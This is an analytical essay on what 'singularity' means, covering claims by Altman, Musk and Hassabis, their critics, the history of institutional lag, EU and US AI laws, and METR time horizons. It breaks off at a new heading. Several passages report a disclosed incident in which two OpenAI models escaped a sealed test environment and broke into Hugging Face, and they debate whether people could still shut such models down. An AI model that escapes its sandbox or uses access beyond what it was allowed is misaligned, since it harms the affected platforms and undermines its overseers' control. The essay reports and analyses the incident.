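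Superintelligence could also arrive suddenly without a self-improvement loop. AISafety.info defines a "hard takeoff" as a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, and notes that it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human engineers may produce leaps in ability large enough to reach superintelligence before recursive self-improvement does. Evidence that AI is not improving itself would therefore count against an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't rule out a sudden transition.

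### Has AI begun to improve itself?

In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that the industry had reached "soft self-improvement" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He meant that AI coding systems were making human engineers much more productive. He said all the leading laboratories were working towards a stronger version, which would bring faster research and new risks.

Axios reported that by August Anthropic was saying its model Claude was helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. People still directed the research, but investors were preparing for full recursive self-improvement. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that planned to use an automated research system to improve its own AI first. Another company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.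 This shows that well-informed people expected AI to improve itself without human direction, though investors have also spent a great deal on technologies that never worked.

Riemer and Peter raise a more basic objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a reprint of their reply to Altman. Their example is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which two of its models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the two models learned nothing from the break-in. To make them more capable, people would have to train them again, with new data and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

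This shows that such models don't change while they run. But Good's argument requires only that a machine design a better one, which it could do without changing itself. If a model planned and ran the training of its successor, and the successor did the same, that would be recursive self-improvement, even if no model learned anything after its own training.

Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that every improvement to date has happened within a process that humans started. This dependence on humans is the important thing to track, and it can change by degrees. Davidson and colleagues suggest one way to measure it, which is to compare how much faster research would go with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more human workers. They date the start of the transition to when the AI effect first exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and its end to when it exceeds nine tenths. The transition could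 take anywhere from months to decades.

### What Altman and Musk have claimed

Altman doesn't define "singularity" in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He comes closest when he writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning that people soon take each new AI ability for granted. His use of the word mostly fits the acceleration sense, since he describes progress as an exponential curve that always looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back.

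If the curve looks the same from every point, people in 1925 had as much reason as people in 2025 to say they were in the singularity. Altman could avoid this problem by defining the singularity as a particular rate of progress. He mentions that a decade's research might be done in a year, but he doesn't present that rate as a threshold.

Altman begins the essay with the image of the event horizon, but much of the rest contradicts the idea that change will outrun human understanding and institutions. He admits it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, yet he also writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit." He doesn't expect institutions to fail either. He says people can adapt to almost anything, and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable."

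Altman offers the reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi objects that people did all that in 1000 BCE, so it leaves room for almost any change short of extinction. He also argues that people can't adapt to everything, since some changes kill them and others leave them competing with something far more capable. His example is chess. After computers overtook people, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a short time, but soon the person had nothing to add. Altman expects humans and machines to merge slowly, and Zvi thinks the human would end up with nothing to add there too.

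The chess example is good evidence that partnership with machines needn't last, but weaker evidence about society as a whole, because chess players keep their homes and votes even if they lose every game to a computer. Altman had remarked that the approach of superintelligence was less strange than he expected. Zvi's best point is his reply that building something makes the world strange, not being close to building it. If he is right, we can infer little from the calm of 2025 about how gentle the singularity will be.

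On the podcast in July 2026, Altman said "This is the moment", which is hard to reconcile with a singularity that happens bit by bit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman was recalling how distant superintelligent AI had seemed when he and his colleagues discussed it over lunch ten years earlier. That suggests he was using "singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI, or something close to it. But Altman gave no definition, so he may equally have meant that the curve he described in 2025 had become steep.

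Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has used the word in several ways. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that early in 2026 he declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was the year of it. According to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), he explained on a podcast in January that the singularity is "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon." This is nearer to a definition than anything Altman offered. But Musk draws on the fact that nothing that crosses an event horizon can come back, while writers in Vinge's tradition draw on the fact that outsiders can't see past it. These are different claims, because people may be able to foresee a change that they can't reverse.

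Musk also invoked the first property. Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026), an unofficial summary of a podcast from the same month, describes how he compared AI with Stockfish, a chess program whose games against itself contain moves no human can understand. He expected AI to be like that in every field soon. This fits the horizon usage, but it is a forecast. Stockfish had already made chess moves that humans could not understand, and few people outside chess had to respond.

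Later in January, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) uses "singularity" for the moment this happens. If Musk had used the word that way, he would have announced the singularity and then, within weeks, predicted that it was still to come.

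At the end of the month Musk was reacting to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity used much less than a billionth of the sun's power. He seems to be measuring the singularity by how far civilisation has grown, which belongs to the acceleration usage. Moltbook was also poor evidence of a singularity because, as Ma warns, people may have written some of the most sensational posts or prompted the agents to write them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that it had certainly produced a computer security nightmare.

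That summer, according to Axios, Musk supported the claim by saying that AI was "already superhuman at many things". This is true, but Mollick had said much the same of the models of April 2025 without concluding that they were AGI. Electrek reports that Musk had predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. That is a reason to doubt his forecasts, but it is less relevant to whether a singularity is under way, which depends on what he means by the term.

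### Hassabis's era and Amodei's exponential

On 19 May 2026, Hassabis ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood at "the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he told Albergotti that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in".

Hassabis explained the difference that week at Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. AGI is the technology, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. The singularity is the era in and around its arrival, which he thought would be transformative enough to amount to a new era of human history. He expected ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, a decade instead of a century, and multiplied the two to get a hundredfold difference.

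This keeps the machine separate from its effects on the world, as the cellar example does. But Hassabis dates the era by the arrival of AGI, so his meaning falls between the AGI and acceleration usages. If AGI arrived in 2030 and then spread as slowly as in the first case above, the years around 2030 would fit his definition by date but not by effect, because little would have been transformed. He seems not to have allowed for this possibility, probably because he doesn't expect it.

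He also leaves some doubt about whether the era has begun. "The era that we're in" suggests that it has, but being in the foothills suggests that it is still ahead. In the full sentence, which he repeated at Stanford, he said that people would realise about ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills. This makes his claim hard to test until people can look back on the period.

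Hassabis admitted he chose a provocative word on purpose. He told Axios that he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency, and complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AI seriously enough. Mollick worried that expecting a singularity leads people to put off decisions. Both could be right about different audiences. A minister who has never thought about AI may start to when a Nobel laureate uses the word, while one who already expects a singularity may see no point in a five-year plan. Neither Mollick nor Hassabis offers evidence of how people respond.

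Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity". Axios reports that he prefers "the AI exponential", which belongs with the acceleration usage but makes a smaller claim. An exponential has no moment of arrival, and anyone can check whether a particular measure of AI keeps doubling at a steady rate. But a reader could know that AI doubles in ability every few months without knowing whether anyone can foresee the results or whether a government can cope with them. According to AISafety.info, AI safety researchers no longer use the word much either.

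### Which definitions the critics tested

Marcus and the Sydney academics Riemer and Peter all conclude that there is no singularity yet. Marcus says that nobody knows what the word means, so he tries several meanings in turn. Riemer and Peter instead say in the University of Sydney reprint that the term "has a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge's 1993 paper. In their summary, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, which sets off an acceleration so fast that people can no longer predict or control it.

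Vinge was less precise than this. Two of his four routes led to enhanced people instead of independent machines, and by 1998 he considered very fast change only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Riemer and Peter also test only part of their own definition. They ask whether machines improve themselves and surpass people, but not whether progress has become too fast to predict or control. This is reasonable if the definition requires every condition, since one unmet condition is then enough to refute Altman. But it doesn't answer the question for someone who uses "singularity" to mean the loss of prediction or control.

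Their argument that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence leads to a different conclusion from the one they draw. If they are right, the claim that machines have surpassed us in intelligence is meaningless, and no future machine could make it true. OpenAI's charter avoids this problem because its test is whether machines do better than people at most valuable jobs, compared one job at a time. That test doesn't require deciding whether a machine that drafts contracts very well but can't tie a shoelace is more intelligent than a lawyer.

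Marcus's first test is whether technology has escaped human control. He thinks it hasn't, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." A person at OpenAI started the exercise that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and he argues that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safety filters would have prevented the attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, reached a similar conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI that escaped control, set its own goals and could sustain itself. OpenAI's models had left their test environment, but they were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

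Marcus is probably right that people could have switched the machines off at that point, but he adds that greed is the main reason they don't. If nobody is willing to switch the machines off, people have less control than he suggests. If companies can't stop because their competitors won't, the problem is how people make decisions together, and better firewalls would not fix it.

His other tests vary in strength. He is clearly right that people have not merged with computers, as Kurzweil predicted they would. His count of two tasks out of ten is a fair test of Good's version, in which AI far surpasses everyone at everything, though the count is his own and will go out of date as models improve. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that employers who had held back on hiring were adding staff again, some of them because AI had proved costly or limited. That is evidence against the claim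 that AI can already do most jobs, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving, because a firm may hire people this year for work that a machine will take over next year.

Marcus gives the least attention to the use of "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which we can't foresee the future. He says he doesn't think we have lost that ability, and cites an entrepreneur who dismissed talk of a singularity as publicity. A proper test would compare forecasts with results to see whether forecasts had become less accurate. Marcus predicts that superintelligence most likely won't arrive this decade, and he doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity. He considers Hassabis's "foothills" a safer word than Altman's.

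Other sceptics concede more. The Week quotes the commentator Szczerba, who says AI is advancing unusually fast and Altman may be right that a gentler singularity is under way, but sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control." Szczerba accepts something like the singularity in the acceleration sense but rejects the intelligence explosion. Altman claims little more than acceleration in his essay, so the two may disagree mainly about the word "singularity".

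None of these critics tests whether schools, courts and regulators can still keep up with AI, and Marcus's evidence about control and employment doesn't settle it.

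## When did people begin to use the word for institutions that cannot keep up?

People complained that society could not keep up with technology long before anyone called this a singularity. A science-fiction story connected the word to this complaint in 1989, but the clearest definitions of the singularity as a failure of institutions date from 2026.

### The idea before the word

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the problem using coal in *The Education of Henry Adams*, privately printed in 1907. In the chapter "A Law of Acceleration", he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that each ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. In his theory, using new forces trained people's minds, and they then discovered more forces. Knowledge became more complicated as power grew, and Adams thought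 the average mind had already lost track of it by 1850. He wrote that another generation of this would "require a new social mind."

Adams didn't describe this social mind, so it is hard to tell whether he meant better institutions or people who thought differently. He also wasn't certain that people would fail. He wrote that the human mind had adapted successfully for thousands of years, but now "it would need to jump."

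Two years later, in an essay called "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he tried to work out dates by supposing that each phase of human thought lasted the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would give way to an electrical phase of about 17 years and then to a phase of about four, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come around 2025. But the rule gives different answers in different units. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would have lasted 60 months, or only five years.

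The sociologist William Ogburn called this problem cultural lag in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He distinguished material culture, such as tools and machines, from adaptive culture, the laws and customs through which people adjust to them. Material culture usually changes first, and the two fit badly until adaptive culture catches up.

Industrial accidents were one of his main examples. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue his employer and prove negligence. He usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had known the job was dangerous. These rules did less harm when people worked with hand tools in small workshops. By about 1870, railways and factory machinery were injuring workers in large numbers, but the states didn't begin to replace lawsuits with automatic compensation in earnest until about 1910, a lag of about forty years.

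Ogburn thought material culture changed faster partly because inventors kept adding to a growing stock of machines, while few people worked on inventing better laws. The people who are harmed by a bad rule also often can't change it. Workers suffered the injuries, for example, but employers would have had to pay the compensation.

The law's lag behind industrial accidents was not a singularity in the institutional sense, because the problem changed slowly enough for the law to catch up. Machines crushed hands in 1910 in much the same way as in 1870, so a law written for the old accidents also covered the new ones.

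Alvin Toffler, a journalist, wrote about the limits of people rather than laws. In *Future Shock* (1970), he described the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time." Ogburn had compared how fast different parts of society changed, but Toffler argued that change could be too fast for people even if every part of society kept in step. People can take in only so much new information and make only so many decisions, and he expected those pushed past that limit to fall ill, withdraw or choose badly.

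His evidence was research by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored events such as marriage, divorce and a new job. They found that people with high scores were more likely to become ill afterwards. But a divorce is much harder to cope with than a new kind of telephone, so this is weak evidence that technological change makes people ill.

A quicker legislature helps in Ogburn's theory, but in Toffler's it could make things worse, because people have to adapt to institutional changes too. A teacher whose curriculum changes every term, for example, has one more thing to adapt to. Toffler therefore wanted public bodies to screen new technologies before companies released them, which would slow the change itself.

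By 2011 legal scholars were calling this difficulty the "pacing problem." Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, used the term in the subtitle of a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant wrote that the law falls behind because legislators write most statutes as though technology stood still, and because the institutions that could update them have become slower. Legislatures deadlock, and regulators must produce more analysis and survive more lawsuits before a rule takes effect.

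A 1986 American law illustrates the first reason. It let the authorities obtain, without a search warrant, emails that had been on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so it was reasonable to assume that people had abandoned messages they left there that long. Twenty-five years later, the rule was still in force, even though many people kept all their correspondence on a server.

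The second reason is harder to reconcile with the institutional usage, because it means that part of the pacing problem is not about technology. If legislatures and regulators are slowing down, the gap will widen even if technology stops accelerating. A government could also narrow the gap by simplifying its own procedures.

None of these writers called the problem a singularity, and neither did von Neumann in his 1955 essay.

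### Stiegler's definition of 1989

In the 1980s, several writers came close to connecting the word "singularity" with the idea of institutions that cannot keep up. In a 1984 novel, Samuel Delany imagined "cultural fugue", in which technological and cultural complexity runs out of control and destroys all life on a planet. A year later, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Technological Singularity* archived in 2014, Ray Solomonoff proposed an "infinity point" in the development of AI and estimated how much "future shock", Toffler's phrase, people could expect from a scientific community enlarged by AI. He applied the mathematical infinity to the technology and treated the shock as its effect on society.

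Marc Stiegler also used the word in "The Gentle Seduction", a story that the magazine *Analog* published in April 1989. In a passage that SF Dictionary quotes, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us."

The character credits this idea to Vinge, although Vinge had defined the singularity in a 1983 article by the creation of intelligences greater than our own. The difference may come from his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which new technologies appear at shorter and shorter intervals until humans can no longer understand them. A reader who knew the novel but not the article could easily have thought speed was the main point.

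Stiegler's "us" could mean society as a whole, but it probably means individuals, as in Toffler's book, because the story follows one woman who accepts a series of enhancements to her body and mind. The quoted lines define the singularity by people's inability to keep up, which is half of the institutional usage, but they don't mention legislatures or courts.

Few writers seem to have followed him. Brand wrote in 1993 that technology was distorting human institutions, but he treated this as separate from the singularity. SF Dictionary prints seven quotations for the word, dated from 1983 to 2011, and only Stiegler's defines it by the difficulty of keeping up. A passage from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* looks forward to a day when "we control the Singularity", as people learned to control fire, which would make no sense if the singularity were the loss of control.

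### Alzaidi's definition

Alzaidi, writing in the Oman Observer in August 2026, defined the singularity as progress moving faster than institutions can adapt. He added that this is more than a better chatbot or even an AGI system.

Alzaidi thinks institutions are vulnerable because people designed them for a world in which expertise was scarce and information travelled slowly. It then made sense to gather knowledge, pass it up a hierarchy and revise the strategy every three or five years. Those at the top had authority partly because they controlled the information. If AI makes expertise abundant and information fast, much of this structure loses its purpose. Marchant describes institutions that do the right job too slowly, and Alzaidi adds that the job itself may no longer be needed.

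Alzaidi cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations were using AI in 2024, but only 21% of those using generative AI had fundamentally redesigned any of their workflows. Ogburn would have expected this gap, since firms adopt a new tool faster than they reorganise around it. But the survey doesn't show that the firms are overwhelmed, because a firm that uses AI to draft letters may not need to redesign its workflows.

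Alzaidi says AI is weakening the old assumptions "before any true singularity occurs", and that the singularity might come later than Altman expects or "not in its strongest form". The last phrase suggests that he still partly keeps the older meaning, in which the strength of a singularity depends on the machines.

On Alzaidi's definition, whether the singularity happens depends on institutions as much as on AI. The same AI could cause one in a country that revises its rules every five years but not in one that revises them every five months. A government could therefore postpone the singularity by reforming itself, without slowing AI. Vinge's singularity could not differ between countries, because it depends only on whether a mind greater than ours exists. Alzaidi advises organisations on how to change, so he has a professional interest in treating their slowness as the main danger, though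 this doesn't make him wrong.

### Pedersen's countdown

Early in 2026, Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, reached a similar definition by fitting curves to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour over the previous twelve months, meaning abilities that appear in models without anyone having set out to produce them
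- the share of code written by AI, based on figures for the programming assistant Copilot.

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, x = k/(T − t) + c, to each measure. He tried different dates for T and checked how well the curve fitted with each.

The method distinguishes a curve from a straight line because a hyperbola with a distant pole is almost straight over a few years. If the pole is 1,000 years away, the slope increases by only about 1% in five years. If it is ten years away, the slope quadruples in that time. Data that curve towards a pole therefore fit best at one particular T, while data on a straight line keep fitting better as T gets later, so the search finds no best date.

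Of Pedersen's measures, only the count of papers on emergent behaviour produced a date, a Tuesday in July 2034. Removing any other measure didn't change it. After a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating. He interprets the pole as the point when "humans lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines." He calls this the social singularity and says it has already begun.

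Much of the essay is a joke. It has a countdown timer, and Pedersen calls the project "unhinged". He also admits that the date comes from one series and that the excitement might level off. But he seems to mean the social conclusion seriously, and the fit doesn't support it.

One problem is the contrast between steady machines and accelerating people. MMLU scores and AI's share of code can't exceed 100%, so neither could have headed towards infinity. The code series also has only two data points, so a hyperbola can fit it exactly. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because the figures ranged over five orders of magnitude. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, so the number of tokens a dollar buys has been multiplying, which most people wouldn't call a constant rate. The time between releases is a fairer comparison, but it is weak evidence about machines in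 general.

The count of papers is also a poor measure of whether people can make decisions together. It could rise because there are more AI researchers, or because "emergent" has become a fashionable word. It could even mean that people are keeping up, since someone has to study a new behaviour before a regulator can act on it. A count that has followed a hyperbola so far may also stop following it, as world population did.

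Pedersen also lists signs that the social singularity has begun, such as layoffs and delayed regulations. The strength of this evidence doesn't depend on a fitted curve. He writes that the labour market is "snapping", but by his own figures employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025, or 5%.

His most interesting suggestion is that employers are already cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to be able to do later. If so, disruption could come well before the technology does. This is the opposite of institutional lag. Ogburn's legislators reacted forty years late, while these employers are reacting early, possibly to something that won't happen. A society with some institutions reacting late and others early might well struggle to make coherent decisions, but making them all faster wouldn't solve that.

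### The same claim without the word

Others don't use the word "singularity" when they say that institutions can't keep up. One example is Agüera y Arcas's remark about democracies, economies and legal systems. Axios includes the remark in a passage about why even a rapid intelligence explosion in the laboratories could take much longer to change daily life, since companies must first redesign their work, governments must develop expertise, and workers must decide when to trust the machines.

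For Axios, slow institutions delay the effects of the singularity, while for Alzaidi their slowness is what makes it a singularity. Which view is right depends on whether an institution has to act before a technology can spread. If a hospital takes three years to approve a diagnostic program, its patients have to wait that long for it. But if an election authority takes three years to write rules about forged videos, voters will see the videos in the meantime without the protection of those rules.

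William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a longer version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human decision-making would speed up much less. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had a tenth of the time to choose his response.

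The comparison may exaggerate the pressure in any one crisis. The Cuban confrontation lasted as long as it did partly because ships take days to cross an ocean and leaders need time to consult. Faster research wouldn't necessarily shorten those steps. It might instead produce more crises at once than governments have people to handle. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the cause an intelligence explosion, but they don't call the strain on institutions a "singularity".

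In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the AI industry. In response, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The title of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, likewise presents the speed of development as something people can set.

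Marchant used "pacing" for the law's struggle to keep up with technology, and he looked for ways to make the law faster. Amodei uses it for controlling the speed of the technology. Either approach could close the gap between law and technology. But someone could support all three of Amodei's steps purely out of fear of what the machines might do, even if they thought courts and legislatures were coping well. Support for his proposals is therefore poor evidence that people believe institutions cannot keep up.

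### How common the institutional usage is

Changes in Wikipedia's opening definition might suggest a shift towards the institutional usage. The copy archived in September 2014 defined the singularity as "the theoretical emergence of superintelligence through technological means." That text is probably older, since it still calls MIRI the Singularity Institute. By September 2018, *Technological Singularity* opened with the hypothesis that inventing artificial superintelligence would abruptly set off runaway technological growth.

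By May 2019, when intuitivefred888 (2019) reposted the article on a blog in *what is technological singularity that*, the first sentence no longer mentioned superintelligence. It described the singularity as a time when technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". A February 2024 edition of *Technological Singularity* uses the same phrase. In March 2026, its first sentence described growth that "accelerates beyond human control".

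Over these years, the focus of the opening shifted from a kind of mind to a kind of growth, and then to people's loss of control. But the largest change came between September 2018 and May 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't be a response to the recent spread of AI. A single volunteer may have rewritten the sentence for reasons unrelated to how other people used the word.

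Losing control also differs from failing to keep up. People could lose control of a machine that resisted being switched off even if their laws were up to date, or keep full control of a technology that they regulated badly. None of these opening sentences mentions institutions, and the 2026 version then describes Good's intelligence explosion as the most popular form of the hypothesis. Further down, the 2019 copy does report that some scholars think the current speed of change already amounts to a singularity, but someone had marked that sentence as needing a citation.

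Other reference works don't add much independent evidence. *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024), an IBM explainer, describes growth that becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible", almost certainly following Wikipedia, and attributes this to AI that surpasses human abilities and improves itself. EBSCO's *Technological Singularity* mentions technology that may surpass "human control and understanding", which is closer to combining the horizon usage with a loss of control.

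The institutional usage seems rare, though this judgement rests on examples because nobody seems to have counted how often people use the word in each sense. Altman, Musk and Hassabis don't define the singularity by the state of institutions, and Axios, in reporting their claims, defines it as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The explicit institutional definitions come from a management consultant's newspaper column and a half-joking blog post, and there is no sign that either has changed how AI researchers use the word. The idea that institutions are too slow is much more common, but most people who hold it don't call it the singularity.

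Legal scholars use a similar phrase for nearly the opposite idea. In 2016 the Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie described a "legal singularity", a future in which AI helps make the law so complete and predictable that people are rarely uncertain about what it requires.

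## Are institutions being outrun by AI?

Whether institutions can keep up with AI depends on three delays. Governments take time to make rules. Companies and outside evaluators take time to find out what a system can do, or what it has already done. Firms, schools and hospitals take time to start using AI. Slow rule-making and slow detection leave people exposed to harm, but slow adoption can protect them by delaying harms such as misdiagnoses by a hospital's AI.

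### Europe's rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The Commission's *AI Act* web page and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) give the dates of most later steps.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Eight bans take effect, including one on social scoring | 45 |
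| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those providers | 63 |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children | 67 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 87 |

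The delay looks worst for high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications, score exams or help decide who gets a loan. The duties for most of these systems were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them by sixteen months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still seeking comments in November on a draft form for assessing how such systems affect people's rights.

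Part of the delay in passing the EU's AI Act was useful because it gave lawmakers time to address general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text, and lawmakers then added such duties. If the EU had finished in a year, the law would hardly have covered the systems people now worry about most.

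Providers had to obey the new duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the Commission gained this power just days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. A trade group for small technology firms complained that Europe's response to the break-in "has been silence." But the duties already required providers of the most advanced models to address the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. In Ogburn's example, American states took about forty years to change the law on industrial accidents, whereas the EU had a rule before the break-in and lacked only the means to enforce it.

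The Commission used its enforcement power quickly once it had it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after enforcement began. Some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

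Questions are only the start of enforcement, and the Commission has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though a panel of 60 independent experts will support the work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify it.

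The EU can also act fast when hardly anyone objects. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. A ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect eleven months later. Legislators passed it in the same package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. Few people defend the makers of these images, while the high-risk rules would require many employers, banks and schools to change how they work. The difference in speed therefore probably reflects politics more than how quickly a legislature can write a rule.

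### American state laws

American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models, then signed a milder one a year later. The second bill took effect on 1 January 2026, about twelve months after a legislator introduced it. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

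The comparison makes the states look somewhat better than they should, because the European law also covers hiring, lending, policing and education, and 27 countries had a say in it. The states also haven't settled who checks the companies' claims. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, requirements for independent audits were still developing slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

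### Illustration: how far AI moves while a law is made

Comparing the speed of lawmaking with the speed of AI requires a measure of AI's progress. The most widely used comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the AI would succeed half the time.

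*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. More recent accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give a doubling time of four months.

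If a rule takes T months to make and task length doubles every d months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. The European law took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and California's took about twelve months from introduction to taking effect.

| Time to make the rule | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
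| 39 months | 48 times | 860 times |

These factors are large, but they don't identify a point when legislators can no longer keep up. If T and d stay constant, the length of tasks AI can do grows by the same factor during every round of lawmaking. With a seven-month doubling time and 39 months to pass a law, for example, legislators might start when AI can do one-minute tasks and finish when it can do 48-minute ones. A second law, begun then, would be finished when AI could do tasks of about 38 hours, and a third when it could do tasks of about 1,800 hours, most of a working year. By this measure, each group of legislators would be out of date by the same factor of 48.

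Later legislators could still be worse off if a particular task length mattered in itself. For example, an AI might become much more dangerous once it could do all the work of breaking into a company's network, however long that takes a person. The formula contains only the two speeds, so finding that point would require studying network break-ins.

The factors are also less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports the trend, but small errors in the doubling time compound over 39 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of four would raise the factor from 860 to about 1,800, and one of 4.4 months would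 lower it to about 470.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with length for tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that improves 48-fold from a one-minute start makes much of that gain between two and thirty minutes.

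The length of software tasks that AI can complete is also a poor guide to how it does at other kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

More important for institutions, task length doesn't measure harm or power. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, METR's chart doesn't show how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. Programs that undress people in photographs do a short task, yet they caused enough harm for the EU to ban them. An AI's power also depends heavily on what people connect it to. A model with a one-hour horizon and control of a bank's payments could do more damage than one with a one-month horizon and no internet access.

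### Testing that falls behind

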